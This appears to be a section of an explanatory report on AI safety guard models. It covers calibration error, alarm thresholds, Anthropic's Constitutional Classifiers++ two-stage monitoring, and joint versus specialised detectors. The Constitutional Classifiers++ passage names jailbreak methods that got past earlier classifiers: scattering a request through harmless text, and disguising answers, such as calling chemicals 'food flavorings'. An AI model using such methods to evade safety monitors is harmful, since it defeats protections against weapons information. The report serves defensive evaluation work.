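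Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models, most of them now old. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on another. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on answers, so the same confidence score from one model can mean different things for two tasks. A model can also classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written by jailbreak programs, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%.

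One remedy, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen with labelled examples. Liu and colleagues found it more useful for answers, while contextual calibration, which estimates the model's bias from an input without content, worked better for prompts. A combined detector may therefore need a different correction for each task.

Newer models have the same problem with unfamiliar formats. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report in *UniGuard* that every public guard model they tested had an ECE above 30 points on at least one format outside its training data. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, answers, conversations and records of AI agents at work, then trained a small model to treat all versions of a case alike. If the model was 95% confident about one version but gave the correct label an average probability of only 60% on the others, the training penalised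 the excess confidence. Average ECE fell by 35.4 points on three unfamiliar benchmarks. The model judges only safety, so this result doesn't show that safety and grounding scores can be made comparable.

A detector that is well calibrated on a test set can be miscalibrated in use if the base rate changes. Suppose two detectors are calibrated on sets where half the cases are failures. On those sets, a score of 0.9 means the odds of a failure are 9 to 1. In the example's traffic, the starting odds are 200 to 99,800 for jailbreaks and 5,000 to 95,000 for ungrounded answers. Multiplying these odds by 9 and converting them to probabilities shows that the same score means a 1.8% chance of a jailbreak but a 32% chance of an ungrounded answer.

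With correct probabilities, the operator should still use different thresholds. Flagging a case is worthwhile when its probability of being a failure exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 5% if missing a jailbreak is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if missing an ungrounded answer is as bad as a false alarm. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) also advises developers to tune the threshold for their task, because the default of 0.50 can make a model perform much worse than it could.

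### One call without one alarm

The company can get much of the saving from a combined monitor without using a shared score. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes a decision model that takes a situation and several questions in one request, processes the questions in parallel, and gives each answer its own confidence. The company could ask about jailbreaks, hallucination and grounding in one call and apply a separate threshold to each.

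However, the three questions would share one input. Tom's Hardware reports that irrelevant information makes Jev less accurate, and She and colleagues found that retrieved passages can change a safety classifier's verdict. The call would also have to wait until there was an answer to check.

Shared evidence can help when one text explains another. Suppose an employee tells the assistant to count salaries in oranges, one for every £1,000, and it replies that her manager gets "58 oranges". A detector that also reads the prompt can recognise that this reveals the manager's salary, which the answer alone doesn't show. Context can also reduce false alarms, as it did for WildGuard and the other models that Wang and colleagues tested both with and without the answer.

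### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has run large-scale tests of the benefit of reading prompts and answers together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its first system, which had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and harmful content.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two ways past this design. Attackers scattered a request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt, then checks the prompt and answer together as the model writes.

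The exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first check that needs less. It reads every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to that classifier. A false alarm at the first check uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so many more false alarms are acceptable there.

In their two-stage system, the cheap classifier costs about a third as much as the expensive one and passes on about 10% of traffic. The total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. The production version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe that reads the protected model's activations at almost no cost and passes on 5.5%. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores, expressed as log-odds:

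final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Testers looked for jailbreaks that worked on many questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts an attack as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
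| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear, although newer models and more efficient software account for part of it. The evidence on security is weaker because testers found few serious attacks. At the first system's rate, they would find about four in 226,000 attempts on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

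Cunningham and colleagues explain that combining the probe with a classifier works well because the two detectors' scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. This correlation matters because both detectors look for the same failure. If each misses 20% of jailbreaks, together they miss 4% when their misses are independent and 20% when they miss the same ones.

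Averaging the scores makes sense in this system because every part looks for the same failure, but a jailbreak score and a grounding score measure different things. The two-stage design could still help with each failure separately. Suppose the company adds a more expensive check behind the grounding detector in the example, which confirms 95% of the correctly flagged answers and dismisses 80% of the false alarms. Precision would rise from 28% to 65%, while recall would fall from 75% to 71%.

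### Does training on several tasks help?

*WildGuard* (2024) compares one model trained on three tasks with three models that each learned one of those tasks from the same data. IBM has not reported a controlled comparison of this kind for Granite Guardian. The joint model takes a prompt and an answer and labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The table gives F1 scores.

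| Test | Single-task models | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, public datasets | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| Harmful prompts, WildGuard's test | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| Harmful answers, public datasets | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| Harmful answers, WildGuard's test | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Refusals, XSTest | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Refusals, WildGuard's test | 87.3 | 88.6 |

The joint model gained six points on public datasets of harmful answers. The other differences are all 1.3 points or less and could be due to chance. *WildGuard* claims that joint training helped on everything except the XSTest refusals, but the joint model also did slightly worse on the paper's own test of harmful prompts. The results suggest that one model can replace three here with little loss.

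*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains. Average F1 on seven public datasets rose from 82.0 for single-task models to 90.5 for a joint model, although F1 on one dataset fell from 77.8 to 76.2. On another benchmark, F1 fell from 88.3 to 87.3 for prompt injection but rose for the other three tasks. Merging the parameters of joint and single-task models raised the prompt injection score to 88.6.

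However, O'Neill and colleagues, who work at the guardrail company Dynamo AI, gave the joint model a million extra synthetic examples. The single-task models had at most 5,000 each, so the gains may come from more data. One sample training input also includes an explanation that begins "This prompt is unsafe", which gives away the label. O'Neill and colleagues write that they built test inputs as described for training, but they don't make clear whether those inputs include an explanation, which would make the scores meaningless.

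Mo and colleagues argue for separate detectors. They claim that a single model suffers from "task interference" because different threats need different boundaries between safe and unsafe. Their system, RouteGuard, uses a router to send each conversation to one or more of five small specialised detectors, or to none if it looks safe. Covering a new threat requires a new detector and an updated router, but the existing detectors don't need retraining.

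On data from familiar sources, RouteGuard's macro F1 was 71.0, and a single model of the router's size scored 70.5. The gap was much larger on unfamiliar sources, at 30.4 against 19.2. But a single Llama Guard 3 model trained on the same data scored 28.9, and it nearly matched RouteGuard at telling safe from unsafe content, with an F1 of 66.1 against 66.3. RouteGuard also has more parameters because it adds five detectors to the router. The results are therefore better evidence that specialised detectors help to name the type of threat than that tasks interfere with each other.

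Two vendor tests from October 2026 don't show how training one detector for all three failures affects its performance. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) compares the safety performance, cost and speed of Jev and guardrails from Red Hat, which published the test. Jev and the guardrails are different products, so a difference in their scores couldn't show the effect of joint training, and outsiders should repeat the test before relying on it. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) compares eight decision models on hallucination detection, evaluation and routing, but not on jailbreaks.

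None of these comparisons trains joint and single-task models on jailbreaks, hallucination and grounding. *WildGuard* comes closest in method, but its three tasks are much more alike. They all use the same prompt and answer, and none requires the model to check a claim against a document.
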